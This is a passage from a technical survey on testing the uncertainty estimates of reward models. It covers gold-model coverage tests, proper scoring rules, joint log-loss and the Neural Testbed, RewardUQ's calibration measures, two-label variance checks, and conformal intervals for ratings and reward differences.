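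The tester can also mix annotators with different tastes, for example by drawing each label from one of two gold models at random. Suppose the two gold differences for a pair are 2 and −1. The first response wins 88% of the time under one model and 27% under the other, or 57% overall, which gives a Bradley-Terry difference of 0.30. The average of the two gold differences is 0.5. The tester has to decide in advance which number is the target. Using 0.30 tests whether the interval widths describe the uncertainty from limited data, while using 0.5 tests whether the intervals contain the average person's reward.

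Randomly flipping some of the sampled labels simulates careless annotators. With 10% flipped, a gold difference of 1 appears as 0.78 in the labels and a difference of 3 appears as 1.83, so the proxies underestimate large differences most. As with any bias, more labels make coverage worse. Nobody knows the right flip rate for real annotators, so it is more useful to run the test at 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% and see how quickly coverage deteriorates than to report a single result.

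The tester can also replace the Bradley-Terry rule, for example by having simulated annotators choose at random whenever the gold rewards differ by less than 0.5. The labels for a pair with a gold difference of 0.4 would then imply a difference of zero, so an interval with a half-width of 0.2 would probably miss the gold value. Replacing the logistic function with a normal cumulative distribution function is a weaker test, because after rescaling the two never differ by more than about one percentage point.

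The gold reward can also include a component that doesn't come from a neural network. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking judges against references that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier alongside a held-out judge. For coding prompts, a tester could add 2 points to the gold reward of any response that passes a set of hidden tests. The proxies would have to infer correctness from the text, as they do with human labels. Responses that look right but fail the tests would expose errors that another language model might share.

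These changes cover only mismatches that the tester has thought of and can program. If all current language models misjudge some kind of answer in the same way, and no verifier exists for it, the test will miss the error. People's choices can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who pick an answer that only appears to match their intent, but they exclude this problem from their set-up. If a gold model is trained on such choices, its rewards will reflect the mistaken preference, so intervals with perfect coverage of the gold rewards could still miss what the labellers intended.

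## Scoring uncertainty estimates with proper scoring rules

A method could pass a coverage test against a gold reward while ignoring the responses. It could give an infinitely wide interval 95% of the time, at random, and an empty interval otherwise. Its coverage would be exactly 95%, overall and for every type of prompt. The flaw would show up only if coverage were measured separately for intervals of different widths.

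Reporting average width alongside coverage rules out infinite intervals, but the two measures together can still favour a bad interval. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a series in which each value is normally distributed with mean x/2 and standard deviation |1 + x/2|, where x is the previous value, so some values are much harder to predict than others. They compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 forecasts. The standard interval extended 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, and the fixed interval was the same for every forecast. The collapsing interval, which an earlier researcher had designed to have the smallest possible average width at 95% coverage, shrank to a single point whenever the standard deviation exceeded 7.36. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The average widths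 were 4.00 for the standard interval, 5.45 for the fixed one and 3.79 for the collapsing one. Coverage and average width together therefore favour the collapsing interval, even though it shrinks to a point when the outcome is most uncertain.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number that depends on the forecast distribution and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as losses, so lower is better. With that convention, a rule S is proper if, for all distributions P and Q,

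E[S(Q, T)] ≤ E[S(P, T)] when the outcome T is drawn from Q.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes the outcome follows distribution Q cannot expect a better score by reporting a different distribution. The rule is strictly proper if Q is the only report with the lowest (best) expected score.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. One criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models adds the squared error to the forecast variance. A smaller variance always lowers the total, so the best strategy is to report no uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery also discuss a loss that increases with an interval's width and drops by a fixed amount when the interval contains the true value. Under that loss, the textbook interval for a mean does worse than one that shrinks to a point when the data are noisiest.

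Four proper scoring rules are useful for reward models. Here t is the outcome, d is the forecast mean and u is the forecast standard deviation.

The log score is −log f(t), where f is the forecast density. For a normal forecast it equals

log u + (t − d)² / (2u²) + 0.92.

For a preference label, f(t) is the probability the model gave to the observed choice, so the log score is the cross-entropy loss used in training.

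The Brier score, (p − t)², applies to labels.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes. It takes the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most v" and integrates it over every threshold v. An equivalent formula is easier to use with an ensemble:

CRPS = E|X − t| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. If three ensemble members predict reward differences of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and the gold difference is 1.5, the average distance to the truth is 0.9. The average distance between two draws is 0.36, so the CRPS is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. A single model that predicted 0.6 would score 0.9, because the CRPS of a forecast without a width is its absolute error.

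The interval score needs only the two ends of an interval. For an interval from a to b with nominal level 1 − α,

interval score = (b − a) + (2/α) · (distance from t to the interval).

The interval score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance from t to the interval, and lower is better. The distance is zero if the interval contains t. For a 95% interval, α = 0.05 and 2/α = 40, so an interval of width 0.4 that misses t by 0.3 scores 0.4 + 40 × 0.3 = 12.4, while one of width 2 that contains t scores 2. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, the standard interval had the best average score, 9.55, followed by the collapsing interval at 10.64 and the fixed interval at 16.09.

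### Scoring against a gold reward

When a gold model supplies the true reward difference, the tester can score each forecast directly, using the mean d and width u from the coverage test. The table gives the expected scores for reward models whose errors are normal and centred on zero. "Error" is the standard deviation of the errors, and "width" is the standard deviation that the model reports.

| Error | Reported width | Coverage of 95% intervals | Log score | CRPS | Interval score |
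|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 2.23 | 0.61 | 8.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 1.42 | 0.56 | 4.68 |
| 1 | 2 | 99.99% | 1.74 | 0.66 | 7.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% | 1.31 | 0.24 | 3.55 |

For a fixed error of 1, all three scores are best when the reported width is right. Halving the width raises the CRPS by only 8% but nearly doubles the interval score. Doubling the width raises the CRPS slightly more than halving it does, whereas the log score and interval score penalise halving more. A tester worried about overconfidence should therefore not rely on the CRPS alone.

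The model in the last row is overconfident by a factor of two, yet it has the best score on every measure because its errors are much smaller. A good score therefore cannot replace a coverage test. Scores combine accuracy and uncertainty, so they are suited to choosing between methods, while coverage is suited to checking a method's stated uncertainty. To test the widths alone, the tester can keep the predictions fixed and compare the scores of different widths.

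Gneiting and Raftery compared scoring rules on 16,015 air pressure forecasts from a five-member weather ensemble. The typical error was 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread was only 2.13. They multiplied every spread by the same factor and looked for the factor that gave the best average score under each rule. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. Under two improper scores, one of which was the forecast density without the logarithm, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have removed nearly all the uncertainty from an ensemble that was already overconfident.

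The largest factor had the best log score because the ensemble sometimes had almost no spread, and the log score penalizes errors heavily in those cases. The same can happen with reward models. If one of 2,000 test pairs has a width of 0.01 and an error of 0.5, its log score is about 1,246, which raises the average by 0.62, more than the gap between the second and third rows of the table. Its interval score is 19, which raises the average by only 0.01. It is worth checking whether a few pairs determine the comparison before trusting an average log score.

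The factor that gives the best interval score also may not give the nominal coverage. For the 90% weather intervals, a factor of 2.11 gave correct coverage, but 1.72 gave the best interval score, with coverage below 90%. Increasing the factor slightly widens each interval in proportion to its spread and shortens any miss in the same proportion. At the best factor, the intervals that miss account for 10% of the total width. If the misses are mostly among narrow intervals, more than 10% of the intervals miss. The two factors agree when every width is wrong by the same factor, so a gap between them is a sign that the widths are wrong by different amounts for different cases.

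Average scores can be compared only if they use the same test pairs and the same reward unit. Halving all the rewards, gold and predicted, halves the CRPS and interval score and lowers the log score by 0.69 without improving the widths.

### One label per pair

Human data usually has one label per pair and no reward. The log and Brier scores still work, but like expected calibration error, they can't distinguish two ensembles that have the same average probabilities but very different spreads.

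Scoring the whole forecast distribution over the preference probability does not help, because of the theorem by Bengs and colleagues about honest reports of epistemic uncertainty. They consider any loss L(report, label), where the report is a distribution over probabilities and the label is a single outcome. Suppose that a forecaster's belief about the probability has mean m. The chance that the label favours the first response is then m, so the expected loss of a report is

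m · L(report, 1) + (1 − m) · L(report, 0).

The spread of the belief does not appear in this formula. A forecaster who is certain that the probability is 0.5 has m = 0.5, and so does one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every report therefore has the same expected loss for both. If the first forecaster's true belief were their uniquely best report, the second would also have a lower expected loss by reporting that belief instead of their own. No loss can therefore be strictly proper for such reports.

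Their theorem is stated for losses that meet one of two conditions:

1. The loss changes almost continuously with the report, and it is lower for one report than for another exactly when the first gives a higher average probability to the label that occurred.
2. Some report has a lower loss than another for a given label even though its average probability for that label is lower, and an extra inequality holds for the losses on the other labels. With only two labels, this means that the first report has the lower loss whichever label occurs, so anyone who believes the second report has a reason to misreport.

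They acknowledge that the two conditions don't cover every possible loss. The first condition is also too broad as printed, since the theorem rules out even proper rules that are not strictly proper. The Brier score of the average probability meets the condition and is proper, though not strictly, because it gives the same score to every report with the same average. The argument with the two forecasters doesn't depend on either condition, so the conclusion about strictly proper rules holds for every loss.

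Losses that do depend on the spread push it in a fixed direction. When m = 0.5, averaging the Brier score over the reported distribution gives an expected loss of 0.25 for the report "certainly 0.5" and 0.5 for "0 or 1, equally likely". Both forecasters therefore minimize their expected loss by claiming to be certain. To counter this, some methods add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the divergence between the report and a uniform distribution. The penalty is infinite for a report of certainty, so even a forecaster who knows the probability exactly must report some doubt, and λ controls how much. Bengs and colleagues prove a similar result for numerical outcomes, and it covers the loss used in deep evidential regression, a popular way to train a network to output its own uncertainty.

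They conclude that one would need to score a forecaster against observed probabilities, which real data never provide. A gold model does provide them, so this problem does not affect the scores in the previous table.

### Joint predictions of several labels

Scoring several labels together avoids the problem. Take again the forecasts "the probability is 0.5" and "the probability is 0 or 1, equally likely". Each gives a 50% chance that one label favours the first response. For two labels on the same pair, the first forecast gives a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both favour the first response. Under the second forecast, the chance is 0.5, because the two labels must agree. In general,

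P(both labels favour the first response) = m² + v,

where m is the mean of the forecast probability and v is its variance. A score for pairs of labels can therefore distinguish forecasts with the same mean and different spreads.

The joint log-loss does this for any number of labels. For an ensemble of K members,

joint log-loss = −log[ (1/K) Σ_k p_k(1) · p_k(2) · … · p_k(n) ],

where p_k(i) is the probability that member k gives to the i-th observed label. The ordinary, or marginal, log-loss averages over the members separately for each label, but the joint loss multiplies first and then averages. If the two labels agree, the certain forecast has a joint loss of 1.39 and the "0 or 1" forecast has 0.69. If they disagree, the "0 or 1" forecast has an infinite loss, because it ruled that out.

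The labels in a joint prediction can come from different pairs. Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two prompts, each with a long and a short response. One member gives the long response a 90% chance of winning on both prompts, and the other gives it 10%. The average is 50% on each prompt, so treating the labels as independent gives a 25% chance that the long response wins twice. The joint prediction is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%. It is higher because the ensemble is uncertain whether annotators like long answers, and one label would largely settle that for both prompts. Joint predictions capture this connection between labels, and the same information determines the width of the interval for a reward difference.

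### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) uses joint predictions to compare methods for estimating uncertainty. Its motivating example has two coins, one known to be fair and one that always lands on the same side, though nobody knows which side. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, so the marginal predictions give no reason to try the unknown coin. But someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin first, keep it if it shows heads and otherwise switch to the fair coin. In the long run this gives heads 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for always tossing the fair coin.

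The testbed generates classification problems in which each input is a pair of random numbers and a randomly initialised neural network sets the probability of each of two labels. The training sets have between 1 and 1,000 examples, with three levels of label noise. After training, each method predicts labels for new inputs, one or ten at a time. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, so a method that predicted them exactly would score zero.

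| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout (randomly switches off units) | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop (learns a distribution for each weight) | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (a network that generates the weights of another) | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
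| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (samples weights from the posterior) | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first three measures barely separate the methods, but the ten-label loss ranges from 0.947 to 1.375. The ensemble with prior functions has the worst calibration error and the second-best ten-label loss. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its loss for ten labels is roughly ten times its loss for one. The plain ensemble did almost no better than the single network, even though Osband and colleagues tried up to 100 members and tuned every method partly on the ten-label loss. As in many reward-model ensembles, its members differed only in their starting weights.

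The two ensembles differed in whether they used prior functions. With prior functions, each member adds the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to its own trainable output. Training makes the members agree near the data, but the fixed networks keep their predictions different elsewhere. The improvement was greatest with little training data.

Osband and colleagues then used the methods to make decisions. In each problem, a learner repeatedly chose among 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, and received a reward of 0 or 1. The learner used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible function from the model's distribution and takes the action that looks best under it. Over 50,000 steps, methods with a lower ten-label loss on the testbed lost much less reward, whereas the one-label loss had no significant correlation with performance. The researchers left out the Monte Carlo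 method because it needed too much computation. The testbed's inputs have only two dimensions, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to reward models, but the experiment shows that calibration error and one-label loss can miss large differences in the quality of uncertainty estimates.

### Epistemic neural networks and reward models

The same group's *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) defines a general class of models that includes ensembles. An epistemic neural network takes a random input z along with the ordinary input, and the variation of its output with z represents epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble, z picks the member. The paper proves that a model with a small marginal log-loss can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small expected joint log-loss over a given number of labels guarantees nearly optimal decisions when the reward depends on that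 many labels.

It also introduces the epinet, a small network that takes z and the internal features of a larger, already trained network as inputs. The epinet's output is added to the larger network's prediction. Like the ensemble in the testbed, it includes a fixed prior network. On the testbed, an epinet had a better joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer than twice the parameters of one member. The result was similar on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, against ensembles of up to 100 full image classifiers. Adding the epinet hardly changed classification error or marginal log-loss, so a test based on those alone would have found no benefit.

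Randomly chosen images are rarely related, so knowing the label of one barely helps predict the others, and the joint loss on ten of them is almost the sum of the marginal losses. Osband and colleagues address this with "dyadic" sampling, which picks two inputs at random and draws every test point in the batch from those two. The repeats make the joint loss sensitive to uncertainty without enormous batches. Response pairs for a reward model have the same problem, since two arbitrary prompts may have little in common.

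Dwaracherla and colleagues applied the dyadic joint loss to reward models. In their ensemble of ten small heads, a penalty pulls each head towards its own random starting weights to keep the heads different. They trained it on 40,000 simulated comparisons and compared it with a reward model with a single head and no width. The two had similar marginal log-losses, but the ensemble's joint loss was much lower. They call this a "sanity check", which is fair because a model without widths treats its errors on repeated labels as independent, so an ensemble can beat it even if the ensemble's widths are far from the right size. They also chose both models' learning rates by joint loss.

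The widths were useful for choosing comparisons. With double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads and shows annotators the response each one scores highest, the reward model needed about 3,000 comparisons to match what random selection achieved with 30,000. Selecting the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference worked well at first but later fell far behind, although it relied on the same kind of ensemble. Because the outcome depends heavily on how the algorithm uses the widths, good performance is little evidence that they are the right size. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses the same design, with small heads held near their starting weights, to draw plausible reward functions during online training.

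### What a good joint score does not prove about coverage

A model can have a nearly perfect joint loss and zero coverage. Suppose the true preference probability for each pair is 0.4 or 0.6, equally often, and a model always predicts 0.5 with a zero-width interval, which never contains the true probability. With two labels per pair, its expected joint loss is 1.3863, while a forecast of "0.4 or 0.6, equally likely" has 1.3855. The difference of 0.0008 is so small relative to its random variation that it would take about 10,000 pairs, each with two labels, to reach two standard errors. Ten labels per pair increase the difference to 0.030, nearly 40 times as much, because ten labels can be paired in 45 ways and two labels in only one. Similar joint losses for two methods are therefore weak evidence that their widths are equally good, especially with few labels per pair.

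Scoring with two labels also tests only the forecast's mean and variance. A normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 gives the same two-label probabilities as an even split between 0.4 and 0.6, but its 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.70. More labels test more features of the distribution, but the ends of a 95% interval depend on the tails, which have little effect on the score.

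Like overall coverage, the joint loss is an average, so it can look good even when the widths for unusual prompts are much too small. It also has no fixed passing score. Without a gold model, part of the loss is irreducible label noise of unknown size, so the tester can say that one method beats another but not that either has 95% coverage.

Scores based on labels give little weight to errors on pairs with a clear winner. If the true reward difference is 0 and a model puts it at 1, the expected log-loss rises by 0.12 per label. If the true difference is 5 and the model puts it at 4, the predicted probability that the better response wins is 98.2% instead of 99.3%, and the expected log-loss rises by only 0.005 per label. An interval extending 0.5 either side of the prediction misses the true difference in both cases.

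## Testing with human labels when the true reward is unknown

Most preference datasets have only one label per response pair. That is enough to test whether a group of preference probabilities is right on average, but measuring how far each probability is from the truth takes several labels for the same pair. Numerical ratings allow another kind of test, which checks coverage of the next rating rather than of the reward.

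### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* evaluates widths using one label per pair. It compares four ways of obtaining them:

| Method | Source of the width | Multiplier β |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 two-layer networks on one fixed language model | 2 |
| Adapters | 8 sets of small added weights (LoRA adapters), each of which fine-tunes the whole language model | Not stated |
| Dropout | 20 random masks that switch off part of a language model's final features | 2 |
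| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for one linear layer on a fixed language model | 0.5 |

The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method calculates a response's reward from how much training raised the response's probability.

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, using about 62,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They then trained on two more datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested all the trained models on RewardBench. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter and dropout methods need more computation, so the researchers used them only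 on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

To evaluate the widths, *RewardUQ* turns the reward intervals into a lower and an upper bound on each preference probability. It sorts the comparisons into bins by lower bound and computes the expected bound calibration error:

EBCE = Σ (n_m / n) · max(l_m − f_m, 0),

where l_m is the average lower bound in bin m and f_m is the observed preference frequency. A bin with an average lower bound of 0.70 and a frequency of 0.66 has an error of 0.04. If the frequency were 0.75, the error would be zero. The upper bounds give the same total, because a lower bound of 0.70 for one response is an upper bound of 0.30 for the other, and the test set includes both orders.

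A second measure, the ranking score, combines accuracy with confidence. It counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. If w is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the proportions of all comparisons that are confident and correct or confident and wrong,

ranking score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

When tuning, the researchers discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, then chose the remaining setting with the highest ranking score.

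The Bayesian head scored highest on ranking in most settings but did worse than the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small heads keep the language model fixed. They improved greatly when that model was already a reward model, but did worse than the adapter and dropout methods when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The parameter search did not include the multiplier β, so some of the differences between methods may come from using β = 0.5 for one and 2 for another.

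Every method had an EBCE below 0.01 with the 0.6-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter general-purpose models. EBCE was typically below 0.04 across all settings, but it rose sharply for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. *RewardUQ* suggests that larger models can overfit.

### Why a low EBCE is weak evidence of coverage

EBCE penalises bounds that are too narrow but not bounds that are too wide, so it is zero if every lower bound is 0 and every upper bound is 1.

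EBCE compares averages, so it can also be zero when the bounds are far too narrow. In the example with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the reward model's interval for every pair corresponds to preference probabilities between 0.55 and 0.65. Annotators choose the first response 60% of the time, which is within this interval, so EBCE is zero even though the interval contains neither true probability.

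If the predicted probabilities are right on average among pairs with the same lower bound, EBCE is zero for intervals of any width. The observed frequency then equals the average prediction, which is never below the lower bound. If every interval has zero width, both bounds equal the prediction and EBCE is exactly half of ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.02 would therefore have an EBCE of 0.01 without any estimate of its uncertainty.

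A high EBCE is more informative than a low one, because the bounds then exclude even the average preference of a group of pairs. *RewardUQ*'s bounds are wide because they add the widths of the two responses' intervals instead of using the width of the interval for the difference. The jump in EBCE at 32 billion parameters is therefore good evidence that the intervals were too narrow or badly centred at that size, while the low values elsewhere provide little evidence about coverage.

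The ranking score guards against infinitely wide intervals, which always overlap and score zero. But with an accuracy of 75%, intervals of zero width score 0.31. The score can also favour widths that are too large. Suppose half the pairs have a true preference probability of 0.9 and half have 0.6, and a model predicts both exactly. Its correct widths are zero, so it scores 0.31. Reporting huge widths for the 0.6 pairs would raise its score to 0.44, because it would no longer make confident predictions on pairs where 40% of the labels disagree with them. That disagreement is aleatoric, so the width of a reward interval should not include it.

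A more recent proposal has a similar limit. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, groups inputs for which a model gives the same distribution of probabilities. The test compares the variance of that distribution with the average squared distance between its draws and the group's observed frequency. For a group with frequency f, that distance is

(f − mean)² + variance,

so it equals the variance whenever f equals the mean, however large or small the variance is. The test is stricter than ECE, because it checks predictions with wide and narrow widths separately. But the model in the 0.9/0.3 example would pass it with any width.

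### Several labels for the same pair

If several people judge the same pair of responses independently, the proportion who choose the first response estimates its true preference probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, applying the logistic function to the endpoints of a reward interval gives a probability interval that can be compared with this estimate. The reward interval contains the true reward difference exactly when the probability interval contains the true probability. Comparing probabilities also avoids infinite values, since ten votes out of ten would imply an infinite reward difference.

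If the true probability that people prefer the first response is 0.7, the proportion who choose it among ten labelers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.145. Suppose a model's interval for this pair runs from 0.55 to 0.75, which contains the true probability. The observed proportion falls inside the interval only if six or seven of the ten people choose the first response, which happens 47% of the time. Counting the other 53% of cases as misses would understate the model's coverage. Reducing the standard error to 0.05, a quarter of the interval's width, would take about 84 labels.

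Even with label noise added to the interval, coverage can fail to reveal a wrong estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If the correct epistemic standard deviation is 0.05 and the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.145, the total is √(0.05² + 0.145²) = 0.153. A model that estimated zero epistemic uncertainty would use 0.145, and its 95% intervals would still contain about 94% of the observed proportions.

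It is better to subtract the noise. For a pair with k labels, observed proportion f and predicted probability p,

estimated squared error = (f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(k − 1).

This estimate can be negative for a single pair, but its average over many pairs equals the average squared error of the predictions. The tester compares that average with the average squared width, both on the probability scale. If the average squared error is 0.010 and the average squared width is 0.0025, the typical error is about twice the typical width.

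For a fixed labelling budget, more labels per pair give a more precise estimate of the predictions' squared error. Suppose the predictions are near 0.5 and typically wrong by 0.1. For the estimate to be two standard errors above zero, the test needs about 2,500 pairs with two labels each (5,000 labels), or about 100 pairs with ten labels each (1,000 labels). But 100 pairs cover few kinds of prompt, and splitting the results by interval width would take many more pairs.

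The correction requires independent labels from the population whose preferences matter. If the same ten people judge every pair, the test measures errors relative to their preferences, which may differ from the population's.

The average squared error does not determine coverage, because intervals that are too narrow for some pairs and too wide for others can still have the right average squared error. Ahdritz and colleagues propose grouping inputs for which a model predicts the same distribution of probabilities, such as the same set of ensemble predictions, and comparing the label counts that distribution implies with the counts that people produce. In the 0.9/0.3 example, an ensemble whose members all predict about 0.6 implies that all ten annotators will choose the first response for 0.6% of pairs, while the real rate would be 17%.

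Ahdritz and colleagues prove that with k labels per input, this comparison checks the first k moments of the distribution (the mean, the variance and so on). Two labels therefore check only the mean and variance, as with the joint scores in the previous section. A distribution that passes is guaranteed to be close to the true one, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If the distribution is right, a set that holds 95% of it contains the true probability for 95% of the inputs in the group.

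### Training on two labels per comparison

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated labels to produce the interval widths as well as to test them. Its model predicts two independent labels for the same input and is given the first label before it predicts the second. The paper compares this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which wouldn't help an expert. The amount the prediction changes after the model is given the first label therefore measures its uncertainty about the label distribution.

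For a preference label, let p be the predicted probability that the first annotator chooses response A, and let p′ be the probability that the second does, given that the first did. The epistemic variance is

V = p · (p′ − p).

In the 0.9/0.3 example, p is 0.6. Most annotators who choose the first response are judging a 0.9 pair, so after one such choice, the probability that a second annotator also chooses it rises to (0.81 + 0.09)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. This gives V = 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which is how far both 0.9 and 0.3 are from 0.6.

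The guarantee depends on the model's joint predictions being calibrated: among inputs that receive the same joint prediction, each combination of labels must occur as often as predicted. Johnson and colleagues prove that the average squared error of p then equals the average of V. The true probability therefore lies outside

p ± √(V/β)

for at most a proportion β of inputs. For 95% coverage, β = 0.05 and the multiplier is 4.47 standard deviations instead of 1.96, because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives an interval of ±0.22. In the 0.9/0.3 example, the interval is ±1.34 and includes every possible probability.

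The method was tested on 5,000 images, each labelled by more than 50 people. A harder version of the test scrambled the middle of each image and added extra classes. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error, both summed over the classes.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
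|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Approximate Gaussian process (SNGP) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on two labels | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP network trained on two labels | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's standard deviation was too small by a factor of about 1.9 on the ordinary images and 3.3 on the harder ones. Its errors nearly tripled on the harder images, but its reported variance and ordinary calibration error did not change. These are image classifiers, but ensembles of reward models could easily fail in the same way, since their members also tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

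A reward model that outputs one score per response can't look at a label before predicting the next, so using this method would mean changing the model. For existing models, Johnson and colleagues have a more practical procedure that works with any predicted probability p and variance v. It needs a held-out set with two labels per comparison, y₁ and y₂, each 0 or 1. For each comparison, the tester computes

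s = (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) / v.

The numerator is the estimated squared error from the previous subsection with k = 2. The average of s should therefore be about 1 if the widths are right, and about 4 if the typical error is twice the width. In the 0.9/0.3 example, the average would be about 156 because the errors are 12.5 times the ensemble's spread. A confidence interval for the average that excludes 1 shows that the widths are wrong.

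The procedure also turns the upper end of that confidence interval, γ, into intervals for the true probability, p ± √(γv/β). It raises very small values of v to a minimum so that s cannot become very large. Johnson and colleagues prove that these intervals have the stated coverage on average over inputs, even if p and v are poor. They note that this is impossible with one label per input without assumptions about the true probabilities.

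The intervals can be too wide to use when there are few comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons and a correct variance of 0.01 for each, γ would be at least about 2.1, and a 95% interval would extend 0.65 on either side of the prediction. For a prediction near 0.5, that includes every probability. Johnson and colleagues used a million comparisons in their illustration. With a smaller set, the average of s is more useful for testing the widths than for building intervals.

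### Conformal intervals for ratings

Some datasets contain numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Pan and colleagues used three such ratings, for helpfulness, overall quality and the severity of harm. They build 90% intervals with conformal prediction:

1. Train the reward model to output K + 1 quantiles of the rating for each response. These divide the range of ratings into K gaps, each of which should contain the rating equally often.
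2. Set aside part of the data for calibration. They used 20% of the training set.
3. For each calibration response, find the shortest block of one gap, the shortest block of two adjacent gaps, and so on. The response's score is the number of gaps in the first block that contains its actual rating.
4. Sort the scores. With 999 calibration responses and a nominal level of 90%, take the 900th smallest and call it m.
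5. For a new response, the interval is the shortest block of m gaps.

For example, suppose K = 4 and the quantiles for a response are 1, 2.5, 3, 3.4 and 4. The shortest single gap is 3 to 3.4, and the shortest block of two gaps is 2.5 to 3.4. A rating of 2.8 has a score of 2 because the block of two is the first to contain it. A rating of 2.2 has a score of 4 because only the full range contains it.

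The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means the calibration responses and the new one are equally likely to come in any order. The new response's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is no larger than m at least 90% of the time. A policy trained to get high rewards breaks this assumption.

The proof also assumes that each larger block contains the smaller ones. Pan and colleagues state this condition only for their stronger result, coverage for each response separately, but the basic guarantee needs it too. Suppose the quantiles are 0, 1, 4, 5.5 and 7, as they might be for an answer that people either dislike or like. The shortest single gap is 0 to 1, but the shortest block of two gaps is 4 to 7. A rating of 0.5 has a score of 1, but the interval for m = 2 misses it. With enough such responses, coverage could fall below 90%.

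Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the next observed rating, so the interval's width is a poor measure of how accurately the model estimates a response's average rating. Suppose a response's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the model's estimate of their average has a typical error of 0.2. A 90% interval for the next rating extends about 1.36 either side of the estimate, so it almost always contains the average. If the model's error doubled to 0.4, the interval would widen by only 8%.

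The interval can also miss the underlying reward. If 92% of people rate an answer 5 and 8% rate it 1, a narrow interval around 5 contains the next rating 92% of the time but never contains the average rating of 4.68.

Pan and colleagues could have computed coverage from the test ratings, but their main results table gives only the errors on the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals. On the overall-quality ratings, the mean squared error for that half was 0.383, compared with 1.481 for a baseline that gives no widths, measured on a random half. The narrow-interval half also had the lower error on the helpfulness and severity ratings. This is evidence that the widths rank responses by likely error, but part of the gain could come from selecting responses on which raters agree.

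The size of the widths matters in their method, because the policy training converts them to a noise variance:

noise variance = (full interval width / z)²,

with z = 1.645 for a 90% interval. A normal interval extends z standard deviations on each side, so its full width is 2z standard deviations and the divisor should be 2z. The formula makes the variance four times too large. A rating with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an interval of width 1.645, which the formula converts to a variance of 1 instead of 0.25.

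The method calculates a "signal" by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the rewards in a group of responses, then weights each response by signal / (signal + noise). If the group variance is 2 and every response has a true noise variance of 0.25, the weight should be 0.88, but the formula gives 0.50. Once the true noise variance reaches a quarter of the group variance, the formula gives a signal of zero, and training almost ignores the rewards of the whole group. The noise variance also includes disagreement between raters, so a response can lose weight even if the model estimates its reward accurately.

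### Conformal sets for the reward difference

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to cover the underlying reward difference instead of the observed label. It first builds a conformal set for each pair's label. This set contains "first preferred", "second preferred" or both, and includes the actual label with probability at least 1 − γ. The method then keeps every reward difference under which the label would fall in this set with probability at least 1 − γ/α.

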